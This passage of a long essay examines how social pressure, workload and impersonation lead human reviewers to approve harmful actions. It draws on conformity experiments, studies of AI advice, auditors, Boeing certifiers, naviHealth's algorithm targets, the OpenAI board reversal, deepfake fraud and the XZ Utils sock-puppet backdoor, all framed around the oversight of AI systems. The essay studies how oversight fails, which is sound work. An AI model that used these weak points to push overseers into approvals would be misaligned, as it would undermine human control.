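Asch also varied the number of confederates. With one confederate, participants gave the wrong answer 3.6% of the time. The rate rose to 13.6% with two and 31.8% with three, then stayed between 31% and 37% for groups of four to 15. The reviewer in the login example has three people against her, an impatient programmer and two approving teammates, which is about the number at which the error rate leveled off.

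One ally made a large difference, much as the refusing peers did in Milgram's laboratory. Asch found that participants made only a quarter as many errors when one other person in the room answered correctly. Errors fell to 9% even when a confederate broke with the group by choosing a line that was worse than the group's. A dissenter who chose a line between the group's answer and the correct one cut errors by only about a third, and most of the remaining errors were moderate, as if participants had settled for his compromise. In a code review, a colleague who suggests approving the change now and fixing the access rule next week might have the same effect on a wavering reviewer.

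Allies can also change their minds. In one version, the partner answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority, after which participants made about as many errors as people who had never had a partner. Errors rose less when the partner instead left for an appointment with the dean. A teammate who raises an objection and then withdraws it may leave the reviewer about as exposed to group pressure as if nobody had objected.

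In another version, 14 participants arrived "late" and wrote their answers down while the rest of the group spoke. Only 12.5% of their answers were wrong, and none followed the group when it chose the worst line. Asch did not consider this fully private, since all but one assumed he would compare their sheets with the group's answers. The sample is small, but the comparison is useful because these participants heard the same wrong answers as those who answered aloud. If participants had gone along with the group only because they took its answers as evidence, writing instead of speaking should have made no difference.

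### Anonymity and commitment

The first section introduced Deutsch and Gerard's distinction between normative and informational influence. Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate the two in an experiment with 101 students at New York University, using Asch's task with three confederates. Each participant judged one series of lines while looking at them and another from memory, which gave 24 chances to agree with a wrong answer from the group.

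Some participants sat face to face with the confederates. Others sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button. The experimenters told each of them that he was "Subject No. 3" and controlled the lights that supposedly showed the others' choices. Some participants also wrote down their answers before they learned anyone else's.

| Situation | Average errors out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Anonymous, in a group competing for a prize | 12.47 |
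| Face to face | 7.08 |
| Anonymous | 5.92 |
| Anonymous, own answer written first on a pad and then erased | 3.90 |
| Face to face, own answer written first on a signed sheet | 2.52 |
| Anonymous, own answer written first on a signed sheet | 1.38 |

Anonymity alone removed only about a sixth of the errors. Deutsch and Gerard inferred that much of the remaining influence was informational, because even people who had little to fear from the others did worse than people judging alone. In Asch's experiment, written answers removed about two thirds of the errors. Anonymity may have had a smaller effect in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment because the participants were strangers to the confederates, so they had less to lose by disagreeing face to face. Many of them also failed to realise that the button made them anonymous, which would have reduced the difference between the anonymous and face-to-face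 conditions.

The prize had a much larger effect. The experimenters told 15 participants that the groups with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets. These participants made more than twice as many errors as others who were equally anonymous, even though every wrong answer hurt their group's chances. Seven of the 15 mentioned feeling obliged to the others, which nobody in the comparison group did, and Deutsch and Gerard attributed the increase to normative influence. The prize may also have led participants to assume that the others were trying harder, so trust in the others' answers could explain part of the increase. Either way, a team bonus that depends on careful reviews could make reviewers less willing to contradict one another.

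Writing an answer down first reduced errors under both conditions. Deutsch and Gerard explained this as a normative influence too, but one that pushes people to stand by their own judgement. Even the erasable pad helped, although only the participant would know what had been on it. It may have worked partly by stopping people from misremembering what they had thought before they saw the lights.

Commitment could also make people resist correct objections. This experiment could not reveal that effect because the group was wrong whenever it disagreed with the participant, so refusing to change an answer always counted as success. At work, a reviewer who has written "safe" may be just as slow to listen to the one colleague who has found the flaw.

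### Replications, payment and opinions

*Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) combined 133 studies from 17 countries that used Asch's line task. Conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s, and it tended to be higher in countries whose cultures value the group over the individual. Some attempts to repeat the experiment had failed, including one with students by two British researchers, Perrin and Spencer, who called Asch's result a "child of its time". Other studies in Britain, Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal found levels of conformity similar to Asch's. Bond and Smith point out that one of Asch's own early error rates had a margin of plus or minus ten percentage points, so some disagreement between studies is expected.

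In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) report a more recent replication at the University of Bern, which recruited 210 people and analysed 202. Each participant judged the lengths of lines alongside five confederates, who gave the wrong answer in six of ten rounds. Participants followed them in 33% of those rounds, which is close to Asch's figure and higher than the 25% average that Franzen and Mader quote from Bond and Smith for 44 strict replications.

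Half of the participants in Bern also received one Swiss franc for each correct answer, on top of 20 francs for taking part. Their error rate was 25%, a statistically significant reduction overall. The reward was small, and Franzen and Mader leave open whether a larger one would help more. Results from earlier studies conflict. Franzen and Mader describe a 1996 study in which Baron and colleagues found that a cash prize roughly halved conformity when the task was easy and increased it when the task was hard. The samples were small, but the pattern makes sense, since people who want to be right have good reason to rely on others when they can't judge the answer themselves. Telling overseers how much depends on their decision may therefore help only when they can check the answer.

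Franzen and Mader then asked participants for yes-or-no opinions on five political questions, after confederates had all given the same answer. When the confederates said trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants said so too, compared with 29% when the confederates said they should not. The average gap across the five questions was 38 percentage points. If some people repeat whatever the group says and everyone else gives their own view, this gap equals the share of repeaters, so it can be compared with the 33% for the line task. Some repeaters would have given the same answer anyway, so the group changed fewer than 38% of the answers. Many oversight decisions, such as whether a risk is acceptable, are more like these questions than like measuring a line.

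It is unclear whether friends exert more pressure than strangers. Franzen and Mader's participants did not know the confederates. In Asch's experiment, participants at one college often knew the confederates. They seemed the most upset by the conflict but made slightly fewer errors than the other participants. Bond and Smith cite one Japanese study in which friends produced much more conformity than strangers and another that did not find the expected differences. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a 2019 experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina in which 76 students conformed more when the majority belonged to their own group.

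### Disagreeing with a machine at work

The answer that everyone around an overseer seems to accept may come from an AI system. *Turning Off Your Better Judgment* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2025) adapted Asch's approach to AI advice in four studies with 1,445 crowd-workers, people who do small paid tasks online. The workers sorted images, a task they could do perfectly without help, while an AI system gave them recommendations that were sometimes wrong. Substantial percentages of workers followed the wrong advice. An earlier version with three studies and 1,085 people, *Turning Off Your Better Judgement* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2023), reported that workers did so in between 8.8% and 26.5% of tasks. Workers were also more likely to follow advice labelled as coming from an algorithm than identical advice labelled as coming from humans.

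Liel and Zalmanson argue that people follow an AI's answer partly because the workplace has made that answer the legitimate one, so disagreeing feels like breaking a norm. As evidence, they report that the workers' discomfort at disagreeing with the AI partly explained their conformity.

The design rules out task difficulty as the reason workers followed the advice. The comparison with human advice shows that the label matters, since the content was the same. But neither result separates social pressure from trust in the machine. A worker who suspects that the algorithm noticed something he missed will also feel uncomfortable overruling it, and the study measured discomfort without varying it independently of trust. Workers also conformed less when they thought their decisions had large real-world effects, which could mean that they stopped caring about the norm or that they looked at the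 images more carefully.

A better test would keep the advice the same and vary who finds out whether workers followed it. If they followed wrong advice less often when they knew their employer would never find out, the difference would be due to social pressure. That pressure would come from the employer, and the AI system would only supply the answer the employer seems to want.

Some evidence suggests that employers do want workers to follow AI advice. BlueSky Thinking's *Workers are punished for overriding AI decisions* describes an experiment by Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam in which people could follow an AI system's recommendation or use their own knowledge, and managers then evaluated the results. TechRadar's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice* reports that managers penalised people who departed from the advice even when it was poor. If real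 workplaces are similar, the discomfort that Liel and Zalmanson measured reflects, at least partly, an accurate sense of what managers will think.

Other experiments point more toward trust in the AI. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes work by Valerio Capraro and colleagues in which AI advice reduced participants' accuracy from 27% to 9% while their confidence rose from 30% to 76%. People who give in against their better judgement should feel less sure of their answers, so these participants probably believed the advice.

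Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, compared the influence of a machine with that of a human majority. Their 165 participants answered moral dilemmas alone, on a video call where four of six confederates answered before them, or after a supposed AI system that was really a set of recordings. The human majority had the most influence. The machine came close when it gave a sentence or two of justification, but had clearly less influence when it gave only an answer. The paper's account of how it scored conformity is hard to follow, so the result needs repeating before it can support the conclusion that machines have to give reasons to exert the pressure people exert just by being present. The review of earlier work in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) doesn't settle the question either. It finds that normative influence from machines is generally weaker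 than from people, though it can grow when a robot looks or behaves more like a human.

### When agreement is evidence

Following colleagues is often rational. Deutsch and Gerard point out that people learn from birth that others' perceptions are frequently reliable, and that a person with his eyes closed might safely stake his life on what a unanimous group reports. In Asch's experiment, people judging the lines alone were wrong 0.7% of the time, so two people working independently would make the same mistake less than once in 20,000 rounds. A participant who heard seven people make the same mistake, and wrongly assumed they were reporting what they saw, had strong reason to wonder whether he had misunderstood the task.

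This defence does not justify all the conformity in the experiments, because the group's answers were equally good evidence whether the participant spoke or wrote. But it does mean that an overseer cannot treat all agreement among colleagues as pressure. A small calculation shows how much evidence a colleague's approval provides.

Suppose a reviewer starts out thinking that a change is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A competent colleague who reads the change will approve it 90% of the time if it is safe and 30% of the time if it is unsafe, because he sometimes misses the problem. His approval is three times as likely if the change is safe, so it triples the odds of safety, from 1:1 to 3:1. If two colleagues read the change separately, both will approve it 81% of the time if it is safe and only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) if it is unsafe, so their two approvals raise the odds from 1:1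 to 9:1.

| How the approvals came about | Odds of safe to unsafe | Chance that it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| One colleague read the change | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Two colleagues read it separately | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| One read it and the other copied him | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| One read it; the other had an even chance of reading or copying | 4.4 to 1 | 81% |
| Neither read it | 1 to 1 | 50% |

Every row with two approvals looks the same on the screen. One person who controls several accounts can add as many approvals as they like without adding any evidence. A 90% chance that an action is safe may still be too low if the other 10% is the chance of exposing customer records.

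Colleagues' approvals can also overlap when neither copies the other. If both rely on the same AI-written summary, and it leaves out the rule on customer records, both will miss the problem. In the extreme case, both approve 30% of unsafe changes instead of 9%, and the second approval adds no protection. People seem to be bad at allowing for this overlap. An interview published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes an experiment in which people combined their own reading of a chest X-ray with an AI system's as if the two were independent, although both came from the same image. They became more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain.

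Suspecting that others are just copying the first speaker does not necessarily make them easier to resist. Asch reports that many of the participants who went along with his groups did so despite suspecting that the others were "sheep" in this way. He thought that a consensus is productive only if each person contributes independently from their own experience and insight.

Careful reviewers can destroy that independence without being afraid or lazy. Suppose a third colleague sees the two separate approvals, reads the change and finds what looks like a problem. On the same assumptions, a reader raises a concern about 10% of safe changes and 70% of unsafe ones, so his finding divides the odds that the change is safe by seven, from nine to one to nine to seven, which is a 56% chance. If he votes for whichever is more likely, he approves, and the next person sees three approvals and no sign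 that he found a possible problem. He would have helped her more by writing down what he found, much as Asch's holdouts kept reporting what they saw.

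## Pressure on professional reviewers at work

Auditors check a company's accounts before investors rely on them, and they are trained to withhold approval if the figures are wrong. This makes them much more like trained overseers than Asch's students or Milgram's volunteers, who had no training in saying no. Accounting researchers have put auditors under pressure from superiors and peers to find out whether the training helps.

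### Auditors asked to sign off a wrong figure

Lord and DeZoort (2001), in *The impact of commitment and moral reasoning on auditors' responses*, asked auditors how willing they would be to sign off on the value of a client's equipment. The value was materially misstated, meaning wrong by enough to mislead someone who relied on the accounts. In the case they read, a superior pressed some auditors to sign, peers pressed others, and the rest faced no pressure. Auditors were more willing to sign when a superior pressed them to, and commitment to their firm or profession did not protect them from this pressure.

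Pressure from peers seems to matter less than pressure from superiors. *The impact of social influence pressures, commitment, and personality on judgments* (Tsunogaya, Sugahara and Chand) found that pressure from superiors could impair the judgement of auditors in Japan, while pressure from colleagues had no significant effect. *Tekanan Pengaruh Sosial dalam Menjelaskan Hubungan Moral Reasoning* (Faisal) found that both peers and superiors had an effect, but the participants were 92 accounting students, who may have less confidence in their own views. The students' skill at moral reasoning made no difference to their decisions under pressure.

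The weak effect of peers is surprising given Asch's results, but the method may explain it. Asch's participants could see and hear the people who disagreed with them, while the auditors only read that their colleagues would sign. Even an imaginary boss, however, reminds an auditor of what a real one can do to her. These experiments probably underestimate the influence of a team that a reviewer works with every day.

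The results on commitment count against the earlier suggestion that loyalty to her profession would help an overseer resist pressure. But a protective effect is much harder to detect than the effect of the pressure itself. If commitment halves the effect of a superior's request, and half of the participants are highly committed, a study needs about nine times as many people to detect the halving as to detect the request's average effect. So when a study of ordinary size finds no protection, that is weak evidence that there is none.

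Pressure can also influence people who don't notice it. In another experiment, 69 chief financial officers of public companies decided how far to adjust the value of an inventory. Some of them learned what their chief executive preferred, in the form of either a request or a demand. The request changed their decisions about as much as the demand did, yet those who received it reported no more pressure than those whose chief executive had asked for nothing. Asking reviewers whether they feel pressured will therefore miss those who are influenced without noticing.

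In all of these experiments, however, the consequences were imaginary. A real auditor who signs a false account can lose her licence, which should make her more careful, but her superior can also hold back her promotion.

### Certifying aircraft at Boeing

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees inspect and approve the company's aircraft on the agency's behalf. They are supposed to represent the FAA in this work, but Boeing pays and supervises them. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, put their number at about 1,500. The staff wrote it after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people.

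Boeing surveyed these certifiers in November 2016, and more than 520 responded. Of those, 39% had perceived potential undue pressure, most of them more than once, and 29% were concerned about what would happen to them if they reported it. Their comments mentioned heavy workloads, schedules, and confusion between their two roles. At a 2019 hearing, Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, pointed out that 97% understood the process for reporting undue pressure, but someone can understand the process and still fear the consequences of using it.

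The survey is good evidence that pressure was common, but it does not give a precise rate. If the certification unit was about the same size in 2016, roughly a third of its members responded, and those who had felt pressure may have been more likely to respond. "Potential" undue pressure could also include remarks that a certifier noticed and ignored. However, the experiment with financial officers suggests that the survey missed some cases, since some people who were influenced would not have noticed.

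The FAA (2020) alleged that Boeing managers outside the certification unit had put undue pressure on certifiers at the company's South Carolina plant or interfered with their work. According to Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes Fine of $1.25M on Boeing for Pressuring Workers* (2020), the alleged conduct included harassing people to make them inspect faster and threatening to replace them. After a manager in the unit filed a report of undue pressure, Boeing allegedly declined to interview that manager for a promotion. Colleagues who heard about this would have had reason to think that reporting pressure could hurt their careers.

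Yet the FAA also found that the certifiers in South Carolina had made sure the aircraft were safe before approving them. This is evidence that trained people can refuse under pressure, at least when they are judging whether an aircraft meets a written standard.

The FAA (2025) found that a Boeing employee had pressed a certifier to sign off on a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, although the certifier had determined that it did not comply with the standards. The agency did not announce whether the certifier gave in. It proposed fines of $3.1 million for this and many other violations, and BNN Bloomberg's *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026) reports that Boeing paid in January 2026. Senator Richard Blumenthal had called the fine inadequate because Boeing could absorb it as a cost of doing business.

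The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes a different kind of failure before the two 737 MAX crashes. On several occasions, certifiers knew something important about the aircraft and the FAA did not hear of it. Both planes that crashed had MCAS, software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. One of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". Several certifiers knew about the test, but no rule specifically required them to report it. In 2016 a certifier asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing reviewed the question, made minor adjustments and decided that no requirement had been violated.

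Social pressure is only part of the explanation for these silences. The certifiers took a narrow view of their duty, and some may have sincerely accepted their colleagues' explanations, which would be informational influence. But there were also real incentives to avoid calling MCAS new. In 2013 Boeing employees worried that if they presented it as a new function there might be "a greater certification and training impact". A certifier approved a plan to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Boeing later stressed that the team had agreed to keep the name MCAS, but the record of the meeting shows that the name was to be kept only inside the company.

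Boeing's procedures made it awkward for a worried certifier to go to the FAA. Most certifiers had to go through managers and advisers to reach the agency's specialists, and certifiers could contact the agency directly only to clarify technical points. Under an older system, each certifier had worked with a contact at the FAA. One engineer who had served under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that in the old days "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" for failing to decide as the FAA would. Career risk, which had once pushed certifiers toward refusing approval, later mostly pushed them toward granting it.

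Boeing has since reorganised the unit to protect certifiers from interference. An expert panel found that this had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings, according to AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing’s Safety Journey’*. In its report, published by the FAA, the panel also observed that Boeing paid attention to getting employees to speak up but little or no attention to listening to them. In 2026, the FAA restored Boeing's full authority to certify its aircraft, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026).

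### The algorithm and the one per cent target

The pressure at Boeing came from people who wanted aircraft delivered, but at naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, it reportedly came from a target based on an algorithm. naviHealth managed nursing-home stays for patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of the US public health insurance for older people. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimated how long each patient would need to stay. Case managers monitored the patients, and physicians reviewed whether the insurer should keep paying. An overseer makes a harmful approval if she accepts the algorithm's end date when her own clinical criteria show that the patient still needs care.

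According to the Association of Health Care Journalists (2024), Ross and Herman, two reporters at the health news outlet STAT, found that naviHealth told case managers to keep patients' stays within 3% of the length the algorithm projected, and later within 1%, with no allowance for differences in patients' health. A news report in the AI Incident Database dates the 3% target to 2022 and the 1% target to 2023.

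The algorithm predicted a stay of 16.6 days for one patient. Three per cent of that is about twelve hours, and one per cent is about four. No clinician can judge recovery from an injury that finely. The Online Journalism Awards describe the one per cent as an overall target, so a case manager could perhaps have let one patient stay longer if others left early. But each extra day for one patient would then have been a reason to hurry another.

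STAT also reported that managers disciplined or fired staff who missed the target, according to another news report in the AI Incident Database. Amber Lynch, a case manager the company had fired, told STAT that she had come to see herself as "just a moneymaker for this company". Internal documents that STAT obtained support her account of the targets, though as a dismissed employee she may have a grievance.

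Aaron Albright, a spokesperson for naviHealth, told KFF Health News that the company did not use the algorithm to make coverage decisions, and UnitedHealth and naviHealth repeatedly told STAT that it was only a guide. These statements could be literally true even if everything STAT reported about the target is also true. People would make the decisions, but they would know that their managers were comparing them with the algorithm.

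Some staff argued that a patient needed more time, but the company's physician reviewers then deferred to the algorithm. Ross and Herman found that a medical director cited the 16.6-day prediction when asserting that the patient had recovered enough for payment to stop. A physician could have examined the patient's records before looking at the prediction. A case manager could have written down her disagreement, which would at least have helped the patient to appeal, though neither step would have removed the risk of being fired.

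Patients' families sued in November 2023, alleging in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al* (2023) that the companies deliberately used the 1% target to limit employees' discretion. They also claimed that more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed. Few patients appeal, and those who do probably have the strongest cases, so this figure probably overstates the error rate among all denials. A reversal also doesn't show why the reviewer made the mistake. She might have feared for her job or trusted the algorithm.

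In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith to proceed and dismissed the rest, largely because federal Medicare law overrides them. The surviving claims are based on plan documents that described coverage decisions as made by clinical staff and physicians. The judge did not decide whether the plaintiffs' account is accurate.

The evidence that pressure changed outcomes is stronger here than at Boeing. Several employees described the pressure, documents confirm the targets, and the reviewers' final decisions reportedly followed the algorithm even when colleagues objected. But nobody has published a comparison of decisions before and after the target tightened. If similar patients' stays moved closer to the algorithm's predictions in 2023, and the algorithm hadn't changed, the shift would be hard to explain by anything but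 the target.

### The OpenAI board's reversal

In the third case, the overseers were responsible for a company rather than a particular AI system. In November 2023, a non-profit board of six people controlled OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The board's duty was to the mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors. On 17 November, four of the six removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board.

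Investors immediately pressed for Altman's return, and Microsoft, the largest of them, offered jobs to him and to employees who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated him. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had voted to remove Altman three days earlier and now publicly regretted it. Within five days of the dismissal, the company announced Altman's return. Of the four who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat on the board.

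On one reading, an oversight body made a decision within its powers and other people forced it to back down. Two of the directors who left, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, wrote in *The Economist* in 2024 that a company's self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives. The employees had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares depended on the company's survival. They also had reason to be loyal to a leader they knew, and they had little connection to the board. In their letter they complained that the board had given no evidence for its charge, but they did not show that the charge was false. The 700 signatures were not separate judgements, because the letter circulated among colleagues during a crisis and refusing to sign would have been awkward for anyone who hoped to go on working there.

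Others think the board made a poor decision and the protest corrected it. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for OpenAI, which published a summary in March 2024. The firm concluded that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also noted that the board had acted without a full inquiry, without warning important stakeholders and without giving Altman a chance to respond. These criticisms are serious, but OpenAI published only a summary, and new directors who had joined as part of the settlement oversaw the review. The firm's conclusion that removal was unnecessary also does not show that Altman had been candid.

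Both readings leave out a practical problem. The threat to leave put pressure on the directors, but it also gave them information about what would happen if they refused. If nearly all the staff had moved to Microsoft, the board would have controlled an almost empty company while the same people built the same systems somewhere it had no say. A director who cared only about the mission, and not about being liked, might have reversed the decision for that reason, even if she still thought removing Altman had been right. Refusing had come close to being what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.

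The board could have strengthened its position before the dismissal by asking outside lawyers to investigate, preparing a statement of its reasons and finding an interim leader whom the staff trusted. If employees had heard specific reasons on the first day, they could have weighed them against their loyalty. Some reasons may have been confidential, but the board said so little that others had to come up with their own explanations.

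Pressure almost certainly changed this outcome. The reversal came within days, and nobody had published a finding that cleared Altman in the meantime. It is much less certain that the reversal was a harmful approval. That depends on whether the directors' own criteria, honestly applied to the situation they faced by 21 November, called for holding out.

### How pressure builds without an attacker

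Reviewers come under social pressure when managers judge them by the predictions they are supposed to check, such as an algorithm's estimate of how long a patient will stay in a nursing home. Only reviewers who depart from the prediction then have to explain themselves. Agreement becomes more common, which makes the algorithm look accurate and the remaining objectors look careless. A manager who sincerely trusts this apparent accuracy may tighten the target for how closely reviewers must follow the predictions. The reviewers most inclined to object are then the most likely to leave or lose their jobs, so the team becomes more compliant even if no individual changes her mind. Published reports on naviHealth establish that the company tightened its target and describe dismissals, but the rest of this sequence is an inference about how such a system would behave.

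An AI system can also create pressure by producing a lot of work. Suppose an agent submits 40 code changes a day and a careful review takes 15 minutes. The reviews take ten hours a day, but the reviewer works only eight. If she keeps to her standard, eight changes are still waiting at the end of the first day and 40 at the end of the week. Each belongs to a colleague who may send a polite message asking how it is going. None of them is asking her to lower her standard, but she can't satisfy them all without doing so. Boeing's certifiers listed heavy workload as a cause of undue pressure in its own right.

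Reviewers may struggle to find anyone with the power to relieve such pressure. In 2018 some work groups at Boeing's 737 factory asked their managers about stopping the line to catch up on half-finished aircraft. The managers replied that a pause was impossible because of its effect on suppliers, airlines and the share price, according to a *Seattle Times* report cited by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. A manager who says this may be passing on pressure he would like to escape himself. The example shows how hard a deadline can be to move, but it doesn't show that keeping to the deadline caused harm, since the committee found no evidence that the production problems caused either 737 MAX crash.

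People who want an approval can also keep asking until somebody gives it. In a survey of the FAA's safety staff, one employee complained that companies "keep going up the chain until they get the answers they want". Only a quarter of the staff responded, but 56% of respondents in aircraft certification thought outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. The person who asks again may be honest. A programmer who believes her change is safe and the first reviewer was being fussy will naturally look for a second opinion.

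Suppose that each reviewer refuses a dangerous change nine times out of ten, and that their mistakes are independent. If one approval is enough and the programmer can ask another reviewer after each refusal, the chance that the change gets through is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, where *n* is the number of reviewers she is prepared to ask. The chance is 10% with one reviewer, 27% with three and 52% with seven, even if no reviewer lowers her standards. If the later reviewers also know that the programmer is getting impatient, or that refusing will make them the fourth person to hold up the release, their error rate will probably rise above one in ten.

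## Impersonation and fake identities in security incidents

Real managers pressed the reviewers at Boeing and naviHealth, but someone with no standing in an organisation can create similar pressure by lying about who they are. This is a form of social engineering, which means gaining access or approval by manipulating a person instead of breaking a technical barrier.

An attacker may impersonate someone the target has to heed, such as a finance director, or use sock puppets, which are false identities that make one actor look like several independent people. Impersonation exploits a relationship the target already has, so a single message may be enough. Sock puppets don't need rank or an existing relationship with the target. The target can expose an impostor by calling the real finance director, but can't check sock puppets this way because there is no real person to call.

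Most of the people deceived in the following incidents approved payments, reset passwords or ran software projects rather than overseeing AI systems. Like an overseer, though, each could have refused a request that turned out to be harmful.

### Posing as a boss or a colleague

In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer. The employee suspected fraud, but became less suspicious after joining a video call with people who looked and sounded like the finance chief and several colleagues. Hong Kong police later said that everyone else on the call was a deepfake, a synthetic imitation of a real person's face and voice. The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, about US$25 million, and discovered the fraud only after contacting head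 office.

The employee's first judgement was correct, but seeing familiar people on the call changed it. The call supplied no good evidence that the payments were proper, and the imitations reportedly did little more than give instructions. The fake colleagues probably helped persuade the employee, because each of them seemed to accept that the finance chief was genuine.

The employee's mistake was about who was giving the order. A real finance chief can order a confidential payment, and a competent employee might properly make it. Pressure comes in when the employee has to decide whether to check the caller's identity. Ending the call and ringing the finance chief on a number from the company directory would have exposed the fraud, but it would also have meant telling an apparent superior, in front of apparent colleagues, that he might not be real. This check becomes more awkward as the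 attacker imitates someone more senior. It is unclear from the police account whether the employee felt unable to check or saw no reason to.

Attackers broke into the systems of the British retailer Marks and Spencer in April 2025. In July, its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that they had got in through a "sophisticated impersonation" that also involved an outside company. According to press reports, the attackers posed as employees and persuaded an IT help desk to reset a password. The retailer stopped taking online orders for about six weeks and expected to lose around £300 million in operating profit.

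A help-desk worker who resets passwords has a limited form of an overseer's power, but refusing a caller is difficult because the job is to help and nearly every caller is a real employee who can't work until the desk does. But Norman said that the attackers had the details of the person they were imitating, which suggests that they had prepared for some kind of identity check. If they passed it, the worker may have followed the procedure and felt no pressure. Although his account is good evidence of deception, it is only weak evidence that anyone pressured the help desk.

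Pressure seems to have mattered even less at Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products that suffered a costly cyberattack in August 2023. In July 2025, Clorox sued Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk, for about $380 million. It claimed that a caller had simply asked for access to employees' accounts and that the help desk had handed over credentials without verifying who was calling. The complaint quotes recordings of the calls. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services and that it was not responsible for Clorox's cybersecurity.

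If Clorox is right, the caller had no resistance to overcome. Social pressure matters only when the target has some inclination to refuse. The Arup employee was inclined to refuse at first, but the help desk that Clorox describes never considered refusing. Training its staff to withstand angry callers would not have helped, because they needed an identity check that they used on every call. Still, a missing check can have social causes. A help desk whose callers complain about security questions could lose the habit of asking them, much as telephone orders became routine for Hofling's nurses.

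An overseer who approves an AI agent's actions through a messaging app is open to the same kind of fraud. Someone who can convincingly fake her manager's voice or account could get an action approved by making her believe the manager wants it, without persuading her that it is safe.

### The complaints about XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free data compression package that many Linux systems include. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it, deciding which proposed changes to accept. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) describes how an account called Jia Tan became the project's second maintainer and then planted a backdoor, a hidden way for an attacker to run commands on other people's computers without logging in.

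Tan sent a harmless first change in October 2021, and more followed. On 22 April 2022, an account named Jigar Kumar complained that one of Tan's changes was still waiting, although Collin had already accepted four others. In May, an account named Dennis Ens asked whether anybody still maintained the Java version of XZ. Cox lists seven messages from these two accounts between 22 April and 22 June. Over those two months, the accounts went from complaining about delays to arguing that Collin should hand over some of his work.

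Collin pushed back at first. On 8 June he wrote that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems and other things had limited what he could do, and he reminded readers that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". One of the accounts later cited his health as a reason to give up part of the project. On 29 June Collin described Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already". By 30 December Tan could commit changes directly to the project, and in March 2023 Tan issued a release for the first time.

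Tan added the backdoor on 23 February 2024, almost 28 months after that first harmless change. About five weeks later Andres Freund, a developer outside the project, discovered it and warned the makers of Linux systems. Some test versions of those systems already included it. According to Corbet (2024), in *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, Freund seems to have found the backdoor before anyone could use it.

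Observers widely believe that the complaining accounts were sock puppets. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who noticed that many of the email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in collections of stolen data. Most people who use an address for a while leave some trace of it. The evidence is circumstantial, but it is hard to think of an innocent explanation for several people with no such trace taking an interest in the same small project at the same time.

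Cox concludes that the pressure worked, but his timeline gives some reason for caution about how much it achieved. Collin first mentioned a bigger role for Tan on 19 May, when the two accounts had sent just one complaint and one question. Collin was short of time and Tan had been helping him privately, so he might well have promoted Tan anyway. The later messages probably sped up the promotion and made it harder for Collin to take his time over the decision.

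Corbet also doubts that exhaustion explains everything. Even paid and unstressed maintainers are glad of help, and free software depends on giving responsibility to people they have never met. If he is right, a patient attacker could reach a trusted position in many projects without bullying anyone. Bullying would still affect how carefully an overworked maintainer checks someone who offers to help.

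Collin's decision did harm, but it is hard to call it careless given what he knew. Tan had done months of acceptable work, and the project needed another pair of hands. The accounts pressed Collin to share the power to accept code, without asking him to accept any bad code himself. Once he shared that power, the attacker no longer needed his approval for each change. An overseer may have firm criteria for reviewing actions but hardly any for choosing a fellow reviewer.

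The messages also complicate the expectation, raised earlier from research on generosity, that strangers influence people mainly by supplying information. Kumar and Ens were strangers to Collin, and they made him feel that he was letting people down without offering any expert opinion about the code. They could do this because they claimed to speak for the users of XZ, and Collin could not easily find out what the real users thought. The mailing list was quiet, so two persistent critics could seem to represent the community. Cox records no message from a user defending Collin, who therefore lacked the kind of ally that helped Asch's participants.

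A similar push came near the end of the attack, on 25 March 2024, when an account that had contributed to XZ the year before asked Debian, one of the main Linux systems, to adopt the newest release. Other addresses with no history elsewhere supported the request. Debian adopted the release two days later. Its staff may have been doing a routine update, so it is unclear whether the supporters had any effect, but the attacker evidently thought it worthwhile to pressure the people who distribute software as well as the person who wrote it.

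### The approaches to JavaScript projects

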